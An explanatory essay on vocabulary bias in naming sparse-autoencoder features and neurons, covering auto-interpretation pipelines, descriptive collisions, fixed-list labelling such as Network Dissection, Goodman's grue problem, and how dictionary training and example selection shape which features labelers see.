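# Vocabulary bias when people and AI models name learned features

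## What it means to name a learned feature

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of the work involves finding internal units that respond to particular inputs and describing in a few words what each unit responds to, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "Arabic script". This description is the unit's label, and the person or language model that writes it is the labeler. Networks learn patterns from data, and those patterns need not match existing words, but labelers start from the words they know. Vocabulary bias is the possibility that labelers therefore favour patterns that fit those words and overlook or misdescribe others.

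### From single neurons to directions

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest picture, each position in the list is a neuron. A learned feature is a pattern that the trained network represents in these numbers. "Activation" can mean either the whole list that a layer produces for a given input or the value of a single neuron or feature on that input.

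Some neurons respond to a single pattern. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites neurons in image-recognition networks that respond to curves, to cars and to dog heads at a particular angle. Naming such neurons mostly takes patience, but few neurons in language models are like this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

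The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, spread across many neurons. One active feature then looks like faint activity in several others, but this interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in toy networks but said it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

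If features are directions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. For an activation **x**, the approximation is

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

where **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how active that feature is, and **b** is a fixed offset. An encoder computes each *f*ᵢ from the activation and sets negative values to zero, and a decoder adds up the directions. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on feature activity, which pushes most of the *f*ᵢ to zero for any given input. Words play no part in this objective. They come in afterwards, when someone looks at the dictionary and tries to say what is in it.

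Bricken and colleagues used this method to break a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When the researchers searched for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples, they found only one, and it had just one such example. The features were also generally easier to interpret than the neurons. An annotator scored samples of both without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median neuron scored zero, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12 on a scale where the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

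Most authors use "feature" both for the entries of an SAE's dictionary and for the features that the underlying model is supposed to contain. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the dictionary entries "latents" to keep the two apart. Whether a feature must be understandable to people matters more for naming. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property of the input that people can understand, but decided against it. They pointed out that if AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, discovered an important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first. The rejected definition would also have made vocabulary bias impossible to detect, since a pattern nobody could describe would not have counted as a feature.

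### Too many to read

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and 65% were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million live features. A person who spent five minutes on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need close to 500 years to read them, and they come from just one SAE for one layer. McDougall and colleagues have since released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with between about 16,000 and a million features each. Google DeepMind (2024) suggests that a language model can probably detect millions or even billions of features.

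For comparison, the blinded scoring in *Towards Monosemanticity* covered 162 features and neurons, and its authors called the work labor intensive.

### The usual naming procedure

Researchers leave most of the labelling to language models, a practice called auto-interpretation. It dates to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, for which GPT-4 labelled each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The steps have changed little since. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical pipeline, built for SAE features.

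Paulo and colleagues first run the model over a large body of text, ten million tokens in their case, and record where each feature is active. They then pick passages from these records to show the labeler. The most common choice in the field is the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the feature activates most strongly, but they also sampled weaker ones. Their labeler, a Llama model, was given 40 snippets of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked. For one feature, the snippets included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the labeler described the feature as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Finally, a language model given only the label has to pick out, from other passages, those that activate the feature. Its success rate is the detection score. They estimate that labeling a million features this way would cost about $200.

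Labels that are easy to produce can still be poor. By OpenAI's own scoring, the vast majority of its 2023 labels did poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

A more demanding test of a label is intervention, in which researchers change a feature's value inside the network and see how the output changes. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, gave the model Llama 3.1 the opening "My favorite drink is". Without intervention, the model wrote about margaritas and mojitos. When the researchers turned up a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", it wrote about coffee, as the label suggests. Labels often fail this kind of test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels by prediction and intervention, and found high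 error rates and little causal effect even among the most confident ones.

Neuroscientists do much the same with a tuning curve, which plots one cell's response against a property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar on a screen. They tend to name the cell after the peak of the curve, so a cell that responds most to upright bars is called a "vertical" cell.

### Vocabulary bias and its three forms

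Vocabulary bias is a systematic tendency to notice, keep or describe features according to how well they fit existing words. It mainly affects unfamiliar features, meaning those that no existing word or short phrase picks out. The bias can take three forms. The examples below are invented, and because they have to be explained in print, they are features that a whole sentence can describe but that would be hard to capture in a short label.

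A feature can be dropped from a catalogue because no word fits it. Suppose a feature is active on any number that a reader could have worked out from earlier figures in the same document, such as the total under a column, or a person's age stated after their birth year and a date. The labeler writes "numbers in reports". That label is bad at predicting when the feature is active, so a researcher who keeps only features whose labels predict well removes this one as uninterpretable.

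*The feature gets the nearest familiar word.* Another feature is active where a guest declines an offer but expects the host to repeat it, as custom requires in some places. The labeler writes "politeness". This error is harder to catch because such refusals are polite, so the label fits many of the passages where the feature is active. But someone using the label would also expect the feature to be active on thank-you notes, and it isn't.

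*Several features share one word.* One feature is active on apologies that ask for forgiveness, and another on apologies meant to close a subject. The catalogue lists both as "apologies", which is called a descriptive collision, so anyone who wants to monitor one of them cannot tell which entry to use.

Researchers disagree about how common unfamiliar features are. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words for machine concepts, but they assume that human and machine concepts differ rather than measuring whether they do. In 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for, and listed this as one of several possible limits of its method.

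An obvious objection is that a language can describe nearly anything given enough words. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found three features that respond to base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary data into strings of letters and digits. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third had no apparent pattern until the researchers decoded its top-activating examples and found readable text inside them. I would not call this feature beyond language, since it can be described in plain English, but finding that description took a hunch and some investigation that a labeler with a few dozen snippets would be unlikely to attempt.

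The objection therefore narrows the claim but does not refute it. The narrower claim is about which features a labeler can describe in a short phrase with ordinary effort.

### Faults that look similar

Plenty of labels are wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with vocabulary.

A unit may have several unrelated meanings, such as one that responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean. A new word for that mixture would not help much, because the unit should be separated into parts. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes rival labels for a feature and tests each on 12 passages that should activate it and 12 matched passages that should not. For one feature, a label about code and equations and another about medical research did about equally well, and the system flagged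 the feature as having more than one meaning. This is sensible, but the line between one meaning and several is not clean, because people judge what is unrelated using the concepts they have. Two things that look unrelated to an English speaker could be one pattern without an English name. Training a larger dictionary to see whether the parts separate gives only weak evidence, since larger dictionaries also divide features that had seemed unified. The base64 features, for example, were a single feature in a smaller dictionary.

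The examples used to name a feature may be unrepresentative. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one if the labeler looks only at the examples that activate them most strongly. Even for their Arabic feature, Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens where the feature is strongly active but 25% of those where it is barely active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Better sampling would fix this problem without adding new words.

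A labeler may also get a feature wrong when English has words for it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando studied one feature that responded mainly to informal French, but its first label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. Across their tests, a revised label beat the first attempt for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the labeling and for 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model, with the same vocabulary, wrote both the first label and the revisions, so a fair share of bad labels seem to come from haste.

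It is not always clear whether vocabulary bias explains a wrong label. Ronge and colleagues found a second feature in Llama 3.1, in a later layer, labeled "references to coffee". It is active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When they turned it down and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". A labeler could easily have written "words beginning with coff". Perhaps the examples did not include "coffin", or perhaps the labeler saw it and preferred a familiar topic to a string of letters, which would be the nearest-word form of the bias. This case alone does not show which explanation is right. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature, the label or the intervention is at fault for their misread features in general.

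### What would show a bias

One requirement for showing that a feature has no name is a measure of what the feature does that doesn't depend on words. The detection score doesn't qualify because it tests the label and the feature together. A low score could mean that the feature has no name, that it mixes unrelated things, or that the labeler did a poor job. Setting a feature to zero and recording how much worse the network's predictions become requires no label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this measure to pick the 100 features whose removal does the most damage, and compares them with 100 active features chosen at random. Two language models label both groups and test each other's labels. This design can show whether important features are easier or harder to label than ordinary ones, but it can't by itself show that a lack of words is the reason.

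Interventions can also depend on words. The intervention score that Paulo and colleagues propose measures how much more plausible a language model finds a label after reading the altered output, so an effect with no name would score badly here too. Their separate measure of an intervention's *strength* avoids this problem by tracking how far the network's next-token probabilities move, but it gives only the size of an effect, not its content. To catch a nearest-word label, researchers would also need to compare the label's predictions with a record of which inputs activate the feature and which outputs it changes.

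The other requirement is a comparison between nameable and hard-to-name features that are active about as often and as strongly, in similarly varied contexts, and with about the same effect on the output. If labelers still more often dropped the hard-to-name features, erred toward common words when labeling them, or gave them the same labels as other features, that would be good evidence of bias. Features have to be sorted into nameable and hard-to-name without using the labels under test, or the argument is circular. The sorting should consider outputs as well as inputs, because a feature can be hard to name from one and easy to name from the other. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with no simple description in terms of the text that activates it, but turning it on makes the model produce words associated with reputation.

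Matching features on frequency may be the hardest part. In one dictionary of 131,000 features that Paulo and colleagues examined, 30% were active at most 200 times in ten million tokens. If unfamiliar features tend to be rare, labelers will do badly on them because they have too few examples, regardless of their vocabulary.

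## Why a limited set of labels forces errors

Some naming errors would happen even if every labeler were careful and had no favourite words. When a dictionary has more features than there are labels in use, some features must share a label, and a reader who has only the label cannot tell which feature it refers to.

The ratio of labels to features determines how often a label identifies the right feature. Suppose *N* features share *k* different labels. Someone picks a feature at random, reads out its label and asks a colleague to guess the feature. If *n* features carry that label, the colleague has a 1 in *n* chance of being right. The chance of picking a feature with that label is *n*/*N*, so each label adds (*n*/*N*) × (1/*n*) = 1/*N* to the overall success rate, and all *k* labels together give *k*/*N*. With 1,000 features and 200 labels, the colleague is right one time in five, no matter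 how evenly the labels are spread across the features.

### How much information a label carries

The success rate leaves out how many candidates remain after a label, and it is better to be choosing between two features than among a hundred. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measures this with a standard quantity called mutual information:

I(F;A) = H(F) − H(F|A)

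*F* is a feature picked at random from the *N* features, and *A* is its label (A for "annotation"). *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. Before we read the label, our uncertainty about the feature is H(F) = log₂ *N*. Our average uncertainty after reading it is H(F|A), which equals the sum over all labels *a* of (*n*ₐ/*N*) log₂ *n*ₐ, where *n*ₐ is the number of features with label *a*. The difference, I(F;A) = H(F) − H(F|A), is how many bits of information the label gives about which feature was picked.

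Identifying one of eight equally likely features takes three bits of information. If four labels cover two features each, a label provides two bits and leaves one bit of uncertainty. If one label covers five features and the other three cover one each, a label provides only about 1.55 bits on average and leaves about 1.45.

The number of labels sets a ceiling. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(F;A) also equals H(A) − H(A|F). Each feature has exactly one label, which means that anyone who knows the feature knows the label, and H(A|F) is zero. That leaves I(F;A) = H(A). The entropy of something with *k* possible values is highest when all the values are equally likely, and it is then log₂ *k*. Therefore

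I(F;A) ≤ log₂ *k*

and at least log₂(*N*/*k*) bits of doubt must remain. For the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, identifying one feature takes about 23.5 bits. A list of 1,000 labels could supply at most 10 of them.

Free text is less restrictive than McCann suggests in arguing that short labels are far fewer than the features they have to describe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word strings, and even if only one in 10,000 made sense, 100 million would be left. When people or models write labels freely, the relevant *k* is the number of different labels they actually use, which depends on habit and has to be measured.

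I(F;A) also measures only how well a label identifies its feature, not whether it describes the feature accurately. Numbering the features from 1 to *N* would give the maximum value, even though the numbers wouldn't describe the features. A label shared by 50 features doesn't identify any one of them, but it may be true of them all.

### 722 features, 235 labels

McCann measured these habits in 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand. The features come from SAEs for two small language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. They have only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of them share a label with at least one other feature (a descriptive collision). The label "plural nouns" covers 101 features.

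Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.50 bits, and the labels supply 6.65 of these on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features. By the *k*/*N* rule, a reader who guessed from the label would be right about a third of the time. If the annotators had used all 235 labels equally often, the labels would have supplied log₂ 235, or about 7.88 bits. So 1.62 of the missing bits come from having too few labels, and the other 1.23 come from using some labels much more often than others. A detection score would not measure this loss because it tests one feature at a time.

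McCann treats two labels as the same only if they match exactly. That understates the overlap in meaning: "promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) count as three labels, though they probably mean much the same. But the count also leaves out a separate field in which annotators could add notes. Some notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific text or several languages. Of the 70 features with a note, 39 have one containing a hedge such as "mostly" or "except". The annotators evidently knew more than their labels conveyed. (The totals are slightly off, too. McCann lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, which makes 747, and mentions only one duplicate.)

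A more serious concern is where the features came from. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model chooses between verb forms such as "has" and "have". They gave the model pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference between the verb forms would shift if the feature took its value from the other sentence. They labelled the features with the largest effects, which made up a circuit. They did this for four sentence structures. They also labelled a circuit from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, and two more circuits, one for continuing numbered lists and one for predicting the word "to".

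Most of this material is about grammatical number, and so are 13 of the 15 most common labels, which together cover 307 features, or 43% of the total. The other two are "he" and "she", which fit the biographies. Two of the agreement circuits in each model also share over 85% of their features, so labelling the second one added little variety. Features chosen for their effect on singular and plural verbs would naturally often get the label "plural nouns".

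The 82.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a whole dictionary, though it is hard to say whether it is too high or too low. A random sample of 722 features would cover many more subjects and would probably contain fewer collisions. But in a dictionary of millions of features, most of those that share a given label would fall outside the sample, so it would miss most of the collisions.

Some label sharing is also harmless. The project page for *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes labelling each feature and then grouping the features by function, and repeated labels are useful for this. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 cover features in different layers. McCann counts these as distinct mechanisms, but a model may carry the same information from one layer to the next, in which case the same name is correct. McCann accepts that some repetition may be of this kind, but the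 data do not show how much.

Marks and colleagues also left some Gemma features out of the labelling because they could not interpret them. These features are active mainly on the token that marks the start of a text, and they can have a large effect on the output. It is unclear whether a new word would have helped. Still, readers cannot tell how common influential but hard-to-describe features are from a catalogue that leaves them out.

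McCann did not generate new machine labels, but predicts that language models would produce at least as many collisions, reasoning that the human annotators had more time and had seen each feature's full activation pattern. The claim about activation patterns looks too strong. In an earlier version of the circuits paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe interpreting the classifier's features from the passages and tokens that activated them most, along with the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed the feature. An automated labeler is given fairly similar information. Also, nothing keeps the wording consistent when a language model labels each feature in a separate run, so exact matches could be rarer than among human labels even if the meanings overlap more.

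### Labels from a fixed list

Some methods fix *k* in advance by choosing labels from a list. The best-known early example is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which studied image-recognition networks. The researchers assembled images in which annotators had marked 1,197 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. Each concept corresponded to an English word. The researchers merged synonyms and ignored position, so a "left front cat leg" counted as "cat" and "leg", plus a colour.

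To label a unit, they first found the places in the images where it was most active, setting the cutoff so that 0.5% of all positions qualified. They then compared this region, *M*, with the region *L* that annotators had marked for a concept:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This "intersection over union" is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the images. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. If several concepts passed, the unit was labeled with the highest-scoring one.

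A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the threshold surprisingly low and adds that only a small fraction of units pass it even in ResNet, the network that did best. This is partly because the cutoff for *M* limits it to 0.5% of positions. A concept that fills more than an eighth of the total image area therefore cannot score above 0.04, even if the unit is strongly active only within that concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold did not alter how networks ranked, which supports their comparisons between networks but does little to show that a particular unit's label is reliable.

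A unit that matches nothing on the list gets no label and counts as uninterpretable, even if a person could describe it at a glance. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this and say they planned to add more concepts. Their test with human raters gives an idea of how large the problem is. In the lowest layer of one network, people had written acceptable descriptions for 57 of the 96 units. For those 57, raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the ones from the list. In the highest layer, the gap was smaller, at 91% against 71%.

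The contents of the list explain much of the difference. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, classifies 55 of those 57 low-level units as colour or texture units. The list had 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours.

Free description can also cause errors. For one unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", which looks like an error from picking the nearest available word. For another, it chose "chequered" where people had written "windows", and here the people may have made the error by naming a familiar object.

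A shortage of matches does not prove that a network has learned something foreign to people, because the number of matches depends partly on which directions a researcher examines. Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 units in a network's highest layer with a random rotation. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, even though the rotation preserves all the information in the layer.

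Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, apply the same idea to SAE features. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, using bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. Network Dissection looks for a concept to match each unit, but they search in the other direction, looking for the feature whose active images agree best with the images annotated with a given concept. They measure agreement with the F₁ score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the feature's active images that have the concept and *R* is the share of images with the concept on which the feature is active. Since an SAE may split one concept across several features, their preferred version combines up to three, adding them one at a time to cover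 the images still missing. It counts the group as active whenever any of its features is active.

Features that match nothing have no effect on this score. The largest dictionaries in the study have 4,096 features. With 80 object labels and at most three features per label, at most 240 features can have a match, so at least 94% have none. For the bird attributes, at least 77% have none. Klotz and colleagues point out that their method cannot match concepts missing from the annotations. They suspect that some unmatched features capture low-level or background patterns that matter to the model, but leave the question open. Others may be duplicates or rarely active. Researchers who compare the features of protein models with database entries also have difficulty interpreting features that have no entry.

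A feature can match a label without representing what the label names. In one dictionary, the feature that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four images related to tennis, and one of them showed no ball. A group of features matched to "orange upperparts" was active on birds with orange anywhere, including the belly. Klotz and colleagues therefore ran a second test with pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as a scene with and without an umbrella, and checked whether the matched features changed as expected. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, agreement with the annotations kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked much earlier and then dropped sharply. The larger dictionaries had more features that happened to coincide with a word without tracking what the word refers to.

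*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why searching for the units that match a concept can give different answers from searching for the concept that matches a unit. It treats a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a unit as the set of inputs that activate it. A search for "tiger" will find a unit that is active on every tiger and every car, but "tiger" is not a good label for that unit. Under the paper's definition, the set of tigers and cars is also a concept, although there is no word for it.

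### When a familiar word is a reasonable guess

Counting shows that some features will be mislabeled, but not which ones. Vocabulary bias is a claim about which features are mislabeled, and it is easy to confuse with sensible guessing. If most features do correspond to familiar words, a labeler who starts by expecting a familiar word will be right more often than one who doesn't.

Bayes' rule describes how such an expectation should change with evidence. For two competing labels, it takes this form:

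odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one label is correct, divided by its probability if the other is.

Suppose a labeler is choosing between "plural nouns" and the narrower "plural nouns in scientific writing", and that a quarter of all plural nouns occur in scientific writing. The labeler starts out 99 to 1 in favour of the more familiar label, "plural nouns". Five examples, drawn at random from everything that activates the feature, all come from scientific writing. If the narrower label is correct, this was certain to happen. If the feature responds to plural nouns in general, the chance was (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The evidence therefore favours the narrower label by 1,024 to 1, which is enough to overcome the starting odds and put it ahead by about 10 to 1.

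With only three examples, the familiar label would still have been ahead, by 99 to 64. A labeler who stopped there and wrote "plural nouns" would have made a reasonable choice, but would have been wrong every time the feature was the narrow one. Even a perfectly rational labeler with little evidence errs mainly on unfamiliar features, so that pattern alone is not evidence of faulty reasoning.

The two cases differ in whether the error survives more evidence. Each further example of the same kind multiplies the odds by four, so 20 examples would overturn a starting preference of a trillion to one. The labeler in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues saw 40. If a familiar label persists after that many informative examples, it is more likely that the narrower label was never among the candidates than that the labeler strongly preferred familiar words. A label that is never considered has, in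 effect, a starting probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

The other likely explanation is that the examples could not be used to distinguish between the two labels. The calculation assumes independent random draws, but real examples are often not independent or random. Five passages from the same scientific paper provide little more evidence than one. Top-activating examples can provide no evidence for choosing between the labels, because if a feature is active on all plural nouns but *most* active on scientific ones, its strongest examples will all be scientific as well.

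Two other explanations don't fit this scheme. A labeler may check only that every example fits the label, without asking how surprising the examples would be if the label were correct. Scientific plural nouns are still plural nouns, so the broad label would pass that check no matter how many examples the labeler saw. Or the labeler may know the narrower description and leave it out to keep the label short, as McCann's annotators sometimes did when they put the qualification in a note. In that case, asking for longer labels might be enough to fix the error.

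### Green, grue and entrenched words

The examples alone do not determine which labels should start with higher odds, so the starting odds of 99 to 1 must come from something else. Suppose a labeler has 20 passages and knows only that a particular five activate a feature. Each of the other 15 could activate it or not, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns fit what the labeler has seen.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first examined after *t*.

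Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial only relative to the language one starts from, and that neither "green" and "blue" nor "grue" and "bleen" is the simpler pair in itself. "Bleen" means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", so does the definition of "green". That person would define a thing as green if it is examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen.

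Goodman's solution was to look at how people have used words in the past. He called "green" entrenched because people have relied on it in many predictions, whereas they have relied on "grue" in none. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman's rule is to prefer the one with the better-entrenched words.

Labelers follow something like this rule when they prefer "plural nouns" to a description nobody has used before. Whether they should is less clear than it is for emeralds. Words become entrenched by helping people make predictions about the world, but a network is trained for a different task, such as predicting the next token, and other groupings may be more useful for that task. Still, a language model learns from text that people wrote using their entrenched words, which is a reason to expect it to represent many of the same categories. How much the categories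 overlap is an empirical question, and past labels are weak evidence on it if the labelers considered only familiar words.

Labelers can usually construct the deciding input immediately, while Goodman's observer has to wait until *t* to see an emerald that would settle the matter. For the Llama 3.1 feature labelled "references to coffee", a single sentence about a coffin would be enough to test the label. But someone has to think of "words beginning with coff" as an alternative before they know to try that sentence.

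Goodman meant the rule to allow new words. He distinguished entrenchment from familiarity, and held that a new term can inherit some entrenchment from related, established terms. Scientists keep introducing terms such as "radioactive", so a rule that excluded terms for being new would have been useless to them.

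## Which features and examples the labeler gets to see

A labeler can only describe features in the dictionary, using examples that someone has picked out. Problems can arise before labeling starts, because some patterns never become dictionary entries, researchers discard other entries, and the example passages for the rest come from a limited body of text.

### Patterns that never get their own entry

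Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations accurately, and frequent patterns contribute most to that accuracy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on synthetic data whose true features the researchers knew. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones. SAEs may recover a larger or smaller share of the features in real activations.

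O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, see a similar problem in real models. They argue that an SAE trained on broad text uses up its limited entries on common, generic patterns. SAEs they trained only on medical questions and answers explained up to 20% more variance. But doctors have words for many rare things, so a general SAE may well be missing features that a specialist could name at once.

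The pressure towards sparsity can also distort the entries that do form. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. A dictionary with one entry per feature needs two active entries to reconstruct "blue square". A larger dictionary could have nine entries, one for each combination, and would need only one active at a time. Training favours the nine entries, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

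Feature absorption is a related distortion. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a mathematics feature and an algebra feature. All algebra is mathematics, so both should be active on a page of algebra. But the SAE can use one fewer active feature if the algebra feature also represents the general mathematical content. The mathematics feature then responds to all mathematics except algebra. English has no word for that category, but a new word would be of little use because the pattern is a by-product of how the SAE was trained. A labeler who sees examples from geometry and calculus will write "mathematics", because those examples don't show that the feature is inactive on algebra.

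Tian and colleagues measured how common such gaps are. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write 10 more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The prompt did not include the feature's label. In early trials, adding a label made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

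Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000.

To check whether the language model had simply written bad passages, annotators rated passages without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples. Tian and colleagues conclude that the features are at fault, which seems right for absorption. But an unfamiliar feature could produce the same result if it depends on a distinction that neither the language model nor the annotators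 noticed, because passages on both sides of that distinction would look the same to them. The test cannot show whether a feature has an arbitrary gap or follows a distinction that people overlooked.

### Features that researchers discard

Many studies exclude features that are hard to test. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 examples in two million tokens. They also cut each example down to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and kept a feature only if at least 90% of these excerpts still activated it. In the Gemma dictionaries, these two requirements removed 51% of features at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. The researchers acknowledge that this favours common features and simple ones. The invented feature that is active on numbers a reader could have worked out from earlier figures would fail the second requirement if those figures were usually more than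 ten tokens back.

Researchers also tend to skip dead features. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried to activate 1,850 of them in the model Gemma 2 2B. They worked out which tokens each feature would make more or less likely and built about 1,600 prompts per feature from them. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, but only 9% of those from the MLP layers, which add to that total.

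These features were therefore not all dead, but they are not necessarily important. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was just the marker that opens a text followed by a single token. Sentences written by a language model accounted for only 12%, so some of the features may have no role in ordinary text.

"Dense" features are active on a large share of tokens, often defined as more than 10%, and their examples can look unrelated. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the company's researchers had often assumed these features were uninterpretable noise. When two of them examined the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million, they found plausible interpretations for six, including features for commas, for newlines and for places where a sentence is unlikely to end.

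An average interpretability score can hide dense features, which are active on much of the text. The average counts each feature once, however often it is active, so a few uninterpretable dense features barely change it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025 and tried changing the training penalty to remove dense features. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a critic objected that these features might be part of a real, many-sided pattern that is active most of the time, and that splitting it into rarer pieces could raise the interpretability scores while making the dictionary a worse guide to the network. The researchers agreed that this was plausible and said they had shared the method as a proof of concept.

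Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the network or from the SAE's training. They trained an SAE on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features had no such effect. This is good evidence that the network has signals that are active most of the time. It is weaker evidence that each dense SAE feature is a meaningful unit. Sun and colleagues note that these features could jointly cover the right directions without any one of them matching a feature of the network.

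### The strongest examples from one body of text

The labeler needs examples of each remaining feature, and the choice of text can make a complicated feature look simple. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) demonstrated this early on in BERT, a 2018 language model. The researchers ran a large set of sentences through the model and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in its final layer. These seemed to share a single, simple concept, but when the researchers used a different set of sentences, the same neuron seemed to represent something else. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts found in different datasets as entirely unrelated.

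The 2021 paper suggests that some directions match a concept only within a particular dataset. For example, if a dataset has many sentences on one topic, and these happen to lie far out in the neuron's direction, they will be the neuron's strongest examples. A labeler would then name the neuron after that topic with some confidence. Reading more of the strongest examples from the same dataset would not help much.

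Anthropic had a similar problem with features whose examples seemed to be about making bombs. The examples came from an open-source dataset that the researchers found was too narrow. When they wrote more varied prompts, they saw that one of the features also activated on a bomb emoji and on code defining a "Bomb" class. A username containing "bombayrocks" activated it more strongly than any of the original examples, while "How to make a bomb" reached only 89% of the original maximum.

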